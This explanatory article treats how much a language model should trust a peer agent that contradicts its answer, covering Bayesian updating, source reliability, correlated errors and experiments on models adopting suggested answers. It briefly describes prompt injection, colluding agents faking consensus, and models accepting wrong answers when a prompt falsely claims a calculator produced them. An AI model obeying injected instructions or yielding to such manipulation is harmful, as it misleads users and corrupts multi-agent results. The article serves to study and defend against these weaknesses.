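# How far a language model should trust another agent when deciding whether to change its answer

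## The decision a model faces when another agent disagrees

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now set up several models as agents on the same task, where they take actions and send each other messages. A model that has already reached an answer therefore often receives a message that contradicts it. The model then has to decide how much weight to give the message, which depends on how far it should trust the sender. Researchers in probability theory, the logic of belief revision and the mathematics of group opinion studied versions of this problem before language models existed.

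Suppose a model is asked which of lead, tin, zinc and aluminium melts at the lowest temperature. It picks tin. A second agent then picks lead, and the model must answer again. It can keep tin, switch to lead, or look up the melting points. Tin melts at about 232 °C and lead at about 327 °C, so the first answer was right. But the model has no answer key, and as far as it can tell, the second agent may be more accurate on chemistry questions.

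The receiver is the model that already has an answer, and the partner is the agent that makes the claim. When there are several such agents, each is called a peer. A partner's reliability is the probability that its claim is correct on questions of a given kind. A partner with a reliability of 0.75 on melting points is right on roughly three out of four such questions, but may do far worse on case law.

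Exchanges like this one occur in several arrangements. In a debate, a few models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. In other systems, one agent advises and another gives the only answer that counts. In a chain, each agent starts from the previous agent's result, so an early mistake can carry through to the final one. A contradiction can also come from a source other than a live agent. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved documents, stored memories and the outputs of software tools, alongside messages from peers, as sources of claims that an agent takes up and acts on.

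Some deployments are already large. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which develops Claude, according to company figures that Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The count does not show how many of these agents exchange answers with each other.

### Four outcomes

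The receiver starts out right or wrong, and it ends up right or wrong.

| | Ends on the correct answer | Ends on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts on the correct answer** | Correct answer kept | Harmful switch |
| **Starts on a wrong answer** | Corrective switch | Wrong answer kept |

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), for example, uses the terms harmful and beneficial revision for the two switches. When a question has more than two options, a receiver can also switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from zinc to lead after reading a message that names lead. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which examines debates among models, separates such moves from corrections and from new errors. They fit awkwardly in the table, which counts them as "wrong answer kept" because the final score is the same, but they are still evidence that the partner influenced the receiver.

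A receiver that never yields avoids harmful switches but misses chances to correct its mistakes, while one that always yields has the opposite problem. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the receiver is right 60 times, its partner is right 30 times and neither is right 10 times. A receiver that never yields gives 60 correct answers and misses all 30 chances of correction. One that always yields makes those 30 corrections but also 60 harmful switches, so it gives only 30 correct answers. Yielding at random half the time gives 45 on average. Never yielding works better here only because the receiver is right more often than its partner. If the partner were right 60 times and the receiver 30, always yielding would work better.

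The receiver benefits from yielding mainly when its partner is right. If it yields in 25 of the 30 cases where the partner is right, and in only 10 of the 60 where the receiver itself is right, it finishes with 75 correct answers, more than either agent could have reached alone. To do this, it needs a cue that correlates with the partner being right. The cue can come from the claim, such as a reason that holds up when the receiver works through it, or from what the receiver knows about the partner's reliability. Trust means using the second kind of cue, and it matters most when the message is just "lead" with no reasons.

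The form of another agent's message is a poor guide to whether a model should change its answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a study of agents that pass results along, points out that the same kind of message helps when its content is correct and harms when it is wrong. The rates of harmful and corrective switches are also not directly comparable. The harmful rate covers questions the model first got right, while the corrective rate covers those it first got wrong, and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* notes that these two sets of questions differ in difficulty.

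### Prior, posterior and log-odds

Support for an answer comes in degrees, so a partner's claim can weaken that support without changing the answer. Describing this requires a notion of belief that applies to a machine. Li and colleagues use "belief" to mean a commitment, based on evidence, that an agent stores, updates and uses to guide its later actions. They do not claim that a language model believes things as a person does, and the probabilities below do not depend on that claim either.

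The prior is the probability the receiver assigns to its answer before the partner's message arrives, and the posterior is the probability it assigns to the same answer afterwards. Suppose the receiver's answer is tin, with a prior of 0.8 and a posterior of 0.6. Tin is still the best answer, so an observer who sees only the chosen option sees no change, even though the partner has lowered the probability of tin by 0.2.

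Log-odds are a convenient scale for measuring how far the probability moved. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.39 in this case. Even odds give log-odds of zero, and a claim that is less likely than not has negative log-odds. At 0.6 the log-odds of tin are about 0.41, so the partner's message lowered them by about 0.98.

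The reason to use logarithms is that independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose a second peer, working separately, also names lead, and its claim carries the same weight. The receiver subtracts another 0.98, which brings the log-odds to about −0.6, or a probability of 0.36, so tin is now more likely wrong than right. Although the two messages carried equal weight, the first lowered tin's probability by 0.20 and the second by 0.24, which makes percentages a clumsy way to compare influence. The size of the subtraction should depend on the peer's reliability, by a formula that follows from Bayes' rule.

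This calculation assumes that the peers are independent. If the second peer copied the first, its message adds almost no information, and a receiver that subtracts 0.98 twice has counted the same opinion twice.

### Assigned, reported and revealed trust

"The model trusts its partner at 90 per cent" sounds like a single measurement. It can mean any of three things.

Assigned trust is a trust level or accuracy figure that someone else writes into the receiver's prompt or memory. It usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. The prompt may state the trust level as a number; *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100. It may also convey trust through a story. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts that describe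 an existing relationship between the two models, such as a long collaboration. In both cases, the trust level is only as reliable as the information available to whoever wrote it.

Reported trust is how much the receiver says it trusts the partner when asked. Buyl and colleagues measure it with an 18-item version of Rempel's Trust Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people in close relationships, with items on dependability, faith and predictability. They pose the questions in the partner's name, so the receiver has to tell the partner directly whether it finds the partner dependable, and it can politely say yes without consequence. The researchers suspect that high scores may come mainly from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please whoever they are talking to. A neutral third party might get different answers to the same questions, but these would still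 only be statements about trust.

Revealed trust is the trust implied by how far the receiver's answer moves after the partner's claim. In the example, it is the reliability that would justify the drop of 0.98 in log-odds. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) stresses that models sometimes revise an answer when no other speaker is involved. An experimenter who attributes every change to the partner will therefore overstate the trust, and should instead compare the change with what the same receiver does when it has to answer again and nobody has contradicted it.

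Assigned, reported and revealed trust can differ within one exchange. For example, the system prompt might give the partner's accuracy on questions about metals as 90 in 100. When asked how far it trusts the partner, the receiver replies "eight out of ten". The partner then answers "lead", and the receiver's probability for tin falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, which would be appropriate if the partner were little better than a random guesser. Assigned trust is very high, reported trust is high, and revealed trust is close to zero. A receiver can also show the opposite mismatch by saying it is cautious and then adopting whatever the partner proposes. A developer who tested either receiver only with a questionnaire would misjudge how far it relies on its partner.

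Any of these figures can differ from the partner's actual reliability. If the partner in the example is right on 75 of 100 such questions, the prompt overstates its accuracy, and the receiver acts as if it were less accurate than it is. Calibrated trust is revealed trust that matches actual reliability. The definition uses the receiver's behaviour rather than its reported attitude because the behaviour produces harmful and corrective switches.

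A receiver that follows the prompt exactly, and shifts towards its partner's answer as far as 90 per cent accuracy would warrant, still trusts the partner too much. Whether the receiver is at fault depends on what else it knew about the partner. If it knew nothing else, the prompt's figure may be the best estimate available, but it no longer is after fifty exchanges in which the partner was right 37 times.

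### What trust is easily confused with

An agent's authority to give orders is separate from how far its claims should be trusted. A supervising agent may be entitled to tell the receiver to stop, to work on something else, or to enter "lead" in the answer field. The receiver can comply and still put the probability of tin at 0.8, because the supervisor's authority is not evidence about melting points. Similarly, an encyclopaedia can deserve a great deal of trust on metals without having any authority to give the receiver orders. Treating a source of information as if it had that authority is also dangerous. Li and colleagues describe prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions inside a document, a web page or a tool's output so that the agent follows them as orders instead of assessing them as material.

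Liking is easier to distinguish from trust in theory than in practice. Friendly small talk between two models may make the receiver write more warmly about its partner afterwards, but it provides no evidence on a factual question such as which metal melts first. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human users rate advisers separately for likeability, persuasiveness and reliability. The same separation makes sense for models, since an adviser can be likeable and persuasive but unreliable.

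Competence alone is not enough to justify trust, because a partner may know the right answer and have a reason to give the wrong one. Models of trust in the social sciences therefore distinguish belief in a partner's competence from belief in its willingness to cooperate, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. Reliability, measured as how often a partner's claims are correct, does not separate the two, but this does little harm as long as the partner's motives stay the same.

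Agreement means only that two answers match, so it doesn't show whether one agent trusts the other. If both agents had picked tin from the start, the receiver could regard its partner as worthless and still agree with it. It could also trust the partner a good deal and still disagree because its own evidence was stronger. Agreement among several peers can also mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of an online auction in which a seller controls a group of agents that keep bidding and commenting until an honest buyer infers that the goods must be valuable. The buyer mistakes one opinion for many, and a receiver that counts how many peers agree makes the same mistake whenever those peers share a source.

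Reliance is the concept closest to trust. Research on how people use machines treats trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about what to do, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also states. In these terms, revealed trust is closer to reliance because it is inferred from behaviour. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, point out that a reliable contribution may still deserve a check when a mistake would be serious, while checking an unreliable one brings little benefit if the result could not change the decision. For example, a receiver that looks up the melting point of tin before someone pours the metal does not necessarily distrust the agent that supplied the figure. A change in belief is therefore a clearer sign of trust than a decision to delegate or verify, which also depends on the stakes and the benefit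 of checking.

Confidence is the probability that the receiver assigns to its own answer. In everyday speech the word can also mean trust, and the American Psychological Association's dictionary, as quoted by Buyl and colleagues, defines trust as confidence in the reliability of another person or group. Here, though, confidence applies to an answer and trust to a source. Suppose two receivers both answer tin and trust the partner equally, enough to lower the log-odds of tin by 0.98. One starts at 0.99 and ends at about 0.97, so it keeps its answer, and to an onlooker it seems to have ignored the partner. The other starts at 0.55 and ends at about 0.31, so it has good reason to drop tin.

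## How far a claim should move a belief at a given level of trust

Given the receiver's own confidence and the partner's reliability, Bayes' rule determines how far the receiver's belief should move. The receiver divides the probability of the partner's message if one answer is correct by the probability of the same message if another answer is correct. It then multiplies its prior odds of the first answer against the second by that ratio.

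For example, a receiver is 80 per cent sure that the answer to a two-option question is B rather than A. Its partner, which is right on 70 per cent of such questions, says A. The partner would say A with probability 0.7 if A were true and 0.3 if B were true. The probability that A is true and the partner says A is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability that B is true and the partner says A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Since the partner did say A, the receiver should now be 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 63 per cent sure of B. With a partner that is right 80 per cent of the time, both products are 0.16 and the receiver's confidence in B should fall to 50 per cent. With one that is right 90 per cent of the time, it should fall to 31 per cent.

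On the log-odds scale the whole calculation is one subtraction, where r is the partner's reliability:

log-odds of B afterwards = log-odds of B before − log(r/(1−r))

At r = 0.7 this gives 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which is 63 per cent again. A overtakes B exactly when log(r/(1−r)) is larger than the receiver's own log-odds, so the receiver should switch only when its partner's reliability, r, is higher than its own confidence.

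A receiver can end up giving A only 37 per cent after a partner with 70 per cent reliability says A, because the 70 per cent is an average over many questions and the receiver has its own evidence about this one. A receiver with no view, at 50 per cent each way, would end at 70 per cent for A.

A receiver that keeps B as its answer should still record that its confidence in B has fallen from 80 to 63 per cent. If it went back to 80 and a second, independent partner of the same reliability also said A, its confidence would fall to 63 again instead of 42, and it would wrongly keep B.

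### More than two options

With K options, a partner can be wrong in K−1 ways. Suppose it spreads its mistakes evenly over them. If A is true it says A with probability r, and if any other option is true it says A with probability (1−r)/(K−1). Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives the amount that A gains in log-odds:

log(r/(1−r)) + log(K−1)

The extra term is there because a mistaken partner had several wrong answers available and was unlikely to land on this one.

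| Partner's reliability | Gain for the claimed option, two options | Gain for the claimed option, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.30 |

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-option version as a benchmark for language models. The small models it tests move towards the named option even when the prompt puts the source's accuracy at or below chance. By the formula, a partner that is right 25 per cent of the time on four-option questions gives no information, since random guessing does as well. Below 25 per cent, its claim counts against the option it names. A partner at 40 per cent is wrong most of the time, but its claim still doubles the odds of the option it names. A partner that is always wrong reveals the answer to a two-option question but eliminates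 only one option on a four-option question.

Two old problems about witnesses show how much the number of options matters. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagines that someone draws a number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness picks evenly among the 999 false numbers when he deceives, the formula puts the probability of 79 at 90 per cent. Laplace's *On the Probability of Testimonies* also describes an urn with one white ball and the rest black, and a witness who reports that the white ball was drawn. With a thousand balls and the same witness, the probability of white is under 1 per cent. White was as improbable beforehand as 79, but a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white", so nearly all reports of white are false.

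With K options, the receiver should still switch when the partner's accuracy exceeds the receiver's confidence in its own answer, as long as its remaining doubt is spread evenly. The K−1 then cancels. The rule fails if the doubt is uneven and the partner names the receiver's second choice. For example, if there are four options and the receiver puts 80 per cent on tin and 20 per cent on lead, it should switch to lead when a partner with accuracy above 57 per cent names lead.

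This makes revealed trust harder to measure. In the melting-point example, the partner's message lowered the log-odds of tin by 0.98. If tin and lead were the only options, that drop would imply a reliability of 73 per cent. With four metals to choose from, and all of the receiver's probability outside tin placed on lead, the same drop implies 47 per cent.

### When the reliability is itself uncertain

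A receiver rarely knows exactly how reliable its partner is. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reduce this uncertainty to two possibilities. Either the partner is informative and always reports the truth, or it is uninformative and asserts a claim A with a fixed probability a, whether or not A is true. In *Formal models of source reliability* (2020), Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn compare this model with others and set a at one half, which makes the uninformative partner's report equivalent to a coin toss. The model also suits sources other than speakers. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann study how to confirm a hypothesis with imperfect instruments, such as by repeating a measurement or calibrating the device.

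Let h be the receiver's probability for the claim before it hears it, and w its probability that the partner is informative. After the claim, the two become

belief in the claim = h(w + (1−w)a) / [h(w + (1−w)a) + (1−h)(1−w)a]

trust in the partner = hw / [hw + (1−w)a]

In the running example h is 0.2, because the receiver is 80 per cent sure of B. Suppose w, the probability that the partner is informative, is 0.6. The partner's overall reliability is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the claim raises A from 20 to 50 per cent, as it did for a partner with a known reliability of 80 per cent. The claim also lowers w from 0.6 to 0.375, so on the next question the receiver should treat the partner as about 69 per cent reliable.

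So a surprising claim can make the receiver believe the claim more and trust its source less. An informative partner would have said A only if A were true, which the receiver thought 20 per cent likely, whereas a coin-tosser says A half the time. The message is therefore evidence that the partner is tossing a coin. Trust falls when h is below a and rises when h is above a. If this partner had said B, the probability that it was informative would have risen to 0.71. With four options and an uninformative partner that picks at random, the threshold is 25 per cent.

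People do something similar. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short scenarios in which, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a bad cough. Participants revised their view of the source based on how expected the claim was, and weighed the claim based on who made it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in a study that included sources with a shared background.

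In this method, the receiver judges its partner by its own opinion, so a receiver that is confidently wrong will trust a partner less for correcting it. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither this model nor its main rival solves the underlying problem of establishing from testimony that a source deserves belief.

The rival model, from the philosopher Erik Olsson, lets reliability take any value from always right, through chance, to always wrong. For a single claim on a two-option question, only the average of the possible values matters, and it replaces r in the formula. Their spread affects how the receiver then revises its trust. After a surprising claim, a receiver that expects its partner to be 80 per cent reliable but is not certain has reason to lower that estimate, while one that is certain does not. Olsson's model can represent a systematic liar, which Bovens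 and Hartmann's basic version cannot, but a receiver that uses it may also mistake an honest partner for a liar and treat the partner's true claims as evidence that they are false.

### Doubting the description of the partner

A developer's prompt may say that the partner is 90 per cent accurate, and the receiver may doubt the prompt. The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, analyse this kind of doubt. Their agent hears a signal together with a description of the process that produced it, and gives the description a weight τ (tau) between 0 and 1. The remaining weight goes to an alternative theory of where the signal came from. The agent's new belief in each possible state of the world is proportional to

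[τ × σ(signal given state) + (1−τ) × ρ(signal given state)] × prior

where σ (sigma) is the probability of the signal under the description and ρ (rho) its probability under the alternative.

Suppose the receiver assigns a probability of one half to the partner being 90 per cent reliable, as the prompt states, and one half to the partner guessing between A and B. The partner's overall reliability is then 70 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the receiver's probability for B falls from 80 to 63 per cent. This update follows Bayes' rule, applied to a mixture of the two possibilities, but an observer who took the prompt at face value would expect 31 per cent and might conclude that the receiver had broken the rule.

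Noor and Yang offer a way to distinguish such an agent from one that actually breaks the rule. They use a property called homogeneity, which holds if the agent's resulting belief stays the same when every likelihood of a signal shrinks by the same factor. This change makes the signal rarer but leaves the ratios between the likelihoods the same. An agent that fully trusts the description satisfies homogeneity, while one that only partly trusts it generally does not.

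Their illustration is a text message asking for money, from either a family member or an acquaintance. With invented figures, suppose the family member asks 40 per cent of the time when in need and 4 per cent otherwise, and the acquaintance asks a hundredth as often in each case. Either request is then ten times as likely when the sender is in need. If one person in ten is in need, a reader who is certain the message is genuine concludes in both cases that need is about 53 per cent likely. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that the message comes from a scammer, who always asks, the probability of need falls to 48 per cent for the family member and 13 per cent for the acquaintance. The drop is larger for the acquaintance because acquaintances so rarely ask for money that most requests appearing to come from them are scams. After reading the acquaintance's request, the reader's trust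 that it is genuine falls from 99 to 7 per cent.

Noor and Yang prove that an agent who meets all their conditions for Bayesian updating except homogeneity behaves exactly as if it applied Bayes' rule to such a mixture. The prominent models of non-Bayesian updating that they survey all keep homogeneity. This suggests an experiment in which the receiver, a language model, is told about two partners. One answers every question and is right nine times in ten, and the other answers one question in fifty with the same ratio of right to wrong. A receiver that accepts both descriptions should move its belief equally far for either partner, while one that suspects the second partner is really a machine that answers every question at random should move less for that partner.

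Partial trust also biases the receiver towards its existing opinion when the partner is as good as described. Suppose the partner is right 90 per cent of the time but the receiver treats it as 70 per cent reliable. The receiver starts at 80 per cent for B, which fairly reflects its evidence. Averaged over what the partner may say, its belief in B rises to 83 per cent, whereas with full trust the average would stay at 80. The receiver gives too little weight to both confirmations and contradictions, but underweighting the contradictions has the larger effect. Noor and Yang find this drift towards existing opinion whenever the described process is more accurate, in every state, than the alternative the agent has in mind. The value of τ affects only the size of the drift.

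### What the formula takes for granted

The simple formula depends on five assumptions: the receiver's own confidence is calibrated, the partner's reliability holds for this question, the agents make mistakes independently, the partner spreads its errors evenly, and the partner has no motive to push a particular answer.

Calibrated confidence means that the receiver is right on 80 per cent of the questions where it is 80 per cent sure. Suppose it is right on only 60 per cent of them. If a partner that is 70 per cent reliable then contradicts its answer, B, the receiver's confidence in B should fall to 39 per cent, so it should switch. But if it starts from 80 per cent, it ends at 63 per cent and keeps B. The receiver can therefore make the wrong decision even when it trusts the partner the right amount.

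A partner's average reliability can also fail to apply to a particular question. A partner that is right on 90 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones averages 70 per cent on an even mix. On a hard two-option question, its claim is no more accurate than chance, so a receiver that is 80 per cent confident should stay at 80 per cent.

If the receiver and its partner learned from much the same text, they may well make the same mistakes. Suppose the receiver is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions and the partner on 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 6. When they disagree, the receiver is right 24 times and the partner 14, so the receiver should stay 63 per cent sure of its answer. If both are wrong on 15, those counts become 15 and 5, and the receiver should stay 75 per cent sure. Shared mistakes reduce the effect of agreement far more. Agreement raises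 the receiver's confidence from 80 to 90 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but only to 81 per cent if both are wrong on 15.

The K−1 term assumes that a mistaken partner is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. For cases where some wrong answers are more common than others, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, replace it with a term for how likely a mistaken partner is to give the answer it gave. The model's belief in an answer then rises less if that answer is a common mistake than if it is a rare one.

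When a sender may have a motive to promote one answer, the weight of its claim depends on which answer it supports. Noor and Yang consider a sender who is either truthful or trying to raise belief in one answer. Suppose the sender is 90 per cent accurate if truthful, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it says A whatever the facts. Its claim of A then lowers the receiver's belief in B only to 61 per cent, instead of the 31 per cent that would follow if the sender were known to be truthful. If it says B, the receiver can give the claim full weight and raise that belief to 97 per cent, because a sender trying to promote A would not have said B. This reasoning holds only while the sender expects to be taken at face value. A sender that expects its claims of A to be discounted can occasionally say B to gain trust.

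### A bare claim and an argument that the receiver can check

If the partner gives reasons as well as naming an option, the receiver may be able to test them. Kawada and Kellis use the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, where the correct result is 127. The receiver can easily check the last digit, which must be 7 because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. It can therefore reject a report of 138 however much it trusts the calculator, but this check doesn't reveal that 137 is wrong.

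A check of this kind is further evidence, and its weight depends on what share of wrong answers pass. If correct answers always pass and one wrong answer in ten does, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by ten, which raises its probability from 37 to 85 per cent. If the calculator's usual mistake is to mishandle the tens, most of its wrong answers will pass, so a pass is very weak evidence.

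When the receiver can work through the whole calculation, the partner's reliability no longer matters. A sound proof is just as strong when it comes from a bad mathematician, so the receiver should not add log(r/(1−r)) for an argument it has already verified. But many arguments rest on facts the receiver cannot test, and then the source does matter. If the partner writes that a handbook gives lead's melting point as 327 °C, and the receiver has no handbook, it has to judge both whether the handbook is right and whether the partner copied the figure correctly. Collins and colleagues recount that an older tradition in the study of argument treated every appeal to the source as a fallacy, but that cannot be right for arguments like this one.

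Checking is also fallible, and a partner can choose its arguments to persuade. Suppose a receiver accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments it reads and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. An argument that convinces it should then multiply the odds by only 1.5, which is less than an unsupported claim from a partner with 70 per cent reliability should.

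## Why one trust number per partner is not enough

A partner's reliability is enough to determine how far the receiver should update only if the partner spreads its mistakes evenly and the receiver gives its own earlier evidence full weight. In a September 2026 preprint, Kawada and Kellis, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work out what changes when either condition fails. They also measure how language models respond to suggested answers, and find that the models depart from the update rule in ways that no single trust number can describe.

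### A weight on the prior and a tilt towards the claim

Kawada and Kellis split an update into two parts. The prior weight is the factor by which the receiver multiplies the log-odds it had before the message. The tilt is the amount that the message then adds in favour of the answer it names:

log-odds of the claimed answer afterwards = prior weight × log-odds before + tilt

The odds here compare the claimed answer with one alternative. For a receiver that follows Bayes' rule the prior weight is 1, because a partner's message does not make the receiver's earlier evidence any weaker. The tilt is then

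log(r/(1−r)) − log(m)

where r is the partner's reliability and m is the probability that a mistaken partner would name this particular answer. If the partner spreads its mistakes evenly, m is the same for every answer and so is the tilt. Only then is one trust number per partner enough.

Suppose a partner is right on 70 per cent of melting-point questions with four metals to choose from. When the answer is tin and the partner gets it wrong, it says lead 80 per cent of the time, aluminium 15 per cent and zinc 5 per cent. If it says "lead", the receiver should multiply the odds of lead against tin by 0.7/(0.3 × 0.8), or about 2.9. If it says "zinc", the receiver should multiply the odds of zinc against tin by 0.7/(0.3 × 0.05), or about 47. If the partner's mistakes were evenly spread, both factors would be 7. Its reliability is 70 per cent in both cases, but "zinc" deserves far more weight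 than "lead" because the partner rarely says "zinc" when the answer is tin.

A prior weight below 1 causes a different problem, because the receiver gives too little weight to its own initial belief. Suppose a receiver with a prior weight of 0.4 is 80 per cent sure of B on a two-option question, and a partner with 70 per cent reliability says A. The prior weight shrinks the receiver's log-odds for B from 1.39 to 0.55, and the tilt subtracts another 0.85. The receiver ends at 43 per cent for B and switches to A, whereas Bayes' rule would have left it at 63 per cent for B. If the partner had said B instead, the receiver would have stayed at about 80 per cent when it should have risen to 90.

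The one-number formula, applied to these results, implies that the receiver treats the partner as 84 per cent reliable when it disagrees and 50 per cent reliable when it agrees. If the receiver had started at 55 per cent, the same disagreement would have implied a reliability of 72 per cent. The receiver's tilt is the same in all these cases, so a revealed-trust figure from one question may not apply to the next.

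### What the models did with suggested answers

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none is among the leading systems of 2026. The problems came from eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. In three separate tasks, the model solved each problem alone, judged a suggested answer, and solved the problem with the suggestion in view.

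The suggestions came from a user or a software tool, never from another agent, so applying the results to peers assumes that models treat a peer's message similarly. The prompts also gave no accuracy figure for the source, so the experiments show how models treat suggestions by default but don't test how well they follow a stated trust level.

To estimate the prior weight, the researchers recorded the probabilities a model gave to the suggested answer and the correct one, with and without the suggestion. They then measured how strongly the gap without the suggestion predicted the gap with it. On arithmetic, the nine models tested had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Every model had a lower weight when the suggestion came as a tool's output than when it came from a user. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had a weight of 0.00 after a tool's output, so its initial preference between the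 two answers had no influence on its later one.

A low prior weight can be justified. A weight of 0.29 would correct the overconfident receiver described earlier, which is 80 per cent sure of answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time. Kawada and Kellis take 1 as the rational benchmark, which is right for a receiver with calibrated probabilities. Whether a particular model's discount is too steep depends on how it affects the model's accuracy.

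How often models adopted a wrong number depended on how the prompt described its source. They adopted the same number more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" that number, with a median gap of almost 18 percentage points. The effect didn't require a real calculator, so anyone who can write into the prompt can give an answer extra weight by claiming that one produced it.

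The discount also repeats with each message, because the receiver applies its prior weight to a belief that earlier messages have already changed. With a weight of 0.4, the original evidence keeps 0.16 of its influence after two messages, and the later message counts for more than the earlier one. Kawada and Kellis found order effects in this direction on arithmetic, although the models largely ignored an exact repeat of the same message.

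Under the law, a suggestion changes the standing of only the suggested answer. This is an approximation, because in the experiments the standing of the other answers also changed, by smaller amounts.

### When partner and receiver make the same mistakes

Models are much more likely to adopt some wrong answers than others. Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 unaided answers from each model to an arithmetic problem and identified its most frequent wrong answer, its "attractor". They then suggested either the attractor or another wrong number that was about as far from the correct answer and matched the attractor on whether the last digit was correct. All nine models adopted the attractor more often than the matched number. Gemma-4-31B, generally the best at resisting wrong suggestions, adopted 6 per cent of the matched numbers and 65 per cent of its attractors.

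At these rates, how often a partner that is right on 80 per cent of such problems misleads Gemma-4-31B depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. If its mistakes resemble the matched numbers, about 1 per cent of all its messages lead the model to adopt a wrong answer. If they coincide with the attractors, about 13 per cent do.

A receiver that follows Bayes' rule is also more easily persuaded of a claim it already half believes, so the pattern alone does not show bad reasoning. The receiver goes wrong when it treats the partner's message as independent evidence even though the partner tends to make the same mistake. A developer who tests a receiver with random wrong answers will miss most of this risk.

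Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced a link between the models. The overlap was also greater between more accurate models, so a more reliable partner can be one whose remaining mistakes are closer to the receiver's own.

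In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The vote's lower score is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the 87 per cent figure, because a vote can also score below its best member when it counts weaker models equally.

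Evidence on models from rival companies is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence. However, the main comparison had only 12 cases, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

Two models can fail on the same questions, and they can also pick the same wrong answer when they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) captures both in one measure, the number of questions where both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. The earlier receiver and partner are wrong on 20 and 30 of 100 two-option questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the measure is 6/44, or 14 per cent. If both are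 wrong on 15 questions, it is 15/35, or 43 per cent. Each model's reliability is the same in both cases, so reliability alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

### How reliable a partner must be before it helps

Whether a partner helps also depends on how the receiver does without it. Let G be the receiver's accuracy alone, P+ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and P− its accuracy after a wrong one. If the partner is right with probability r, the receiver's accuracy with the partner is

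r × P+ + (1−r) × P−

This is higher than G when

r > (G − P−) / (P+ − P−)

as long as correct suggestions leave the receiver more accurate than wrong ones. Kawada and Kellis call this threshold the reliability frontier. The numerator is what a wrong suggestion costs the receiver, and the denominator is the difference between getting a correct suggestion and getting a wrong one.

Two hypothetical receivers show how far the threshold can move.

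| | Strong receiver | Weak receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (G) | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy after a correct suggestion (P+) | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion (P−) | 30% | 10% |
| Reliability the partner needs | 69% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy with a partner that is right 60% of the time | 69% | 58% |

The 60 per cent partner costs the strong receiver 6 percentage points and gains the weak one 18.

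The threshold also depends on how the receiver handles suggestions. If training makes the strong receiver more resistant, so that its accuracy rises to 60 per cent after a wrong suggestion but falls to 90 after a correct one, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. The 60 per cent partner then raises the receiver's accuracy from 75 to 78 per cent. Shared mistakes raise the threshold. If the original strong receiver is especially likely to accept the partner's errors, and its accuracy after a wrong suggestion falls to 15 per cent, the partner needs to be 75 per cent reliable.

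A receiver that followed Bayes' rule with an accurate picture of its partner would never lose accuracy on average by listening, since it could always keep its own answer. The strong receiver loses accuracy because it switches to the partner's answer too often when the partner is wrong.

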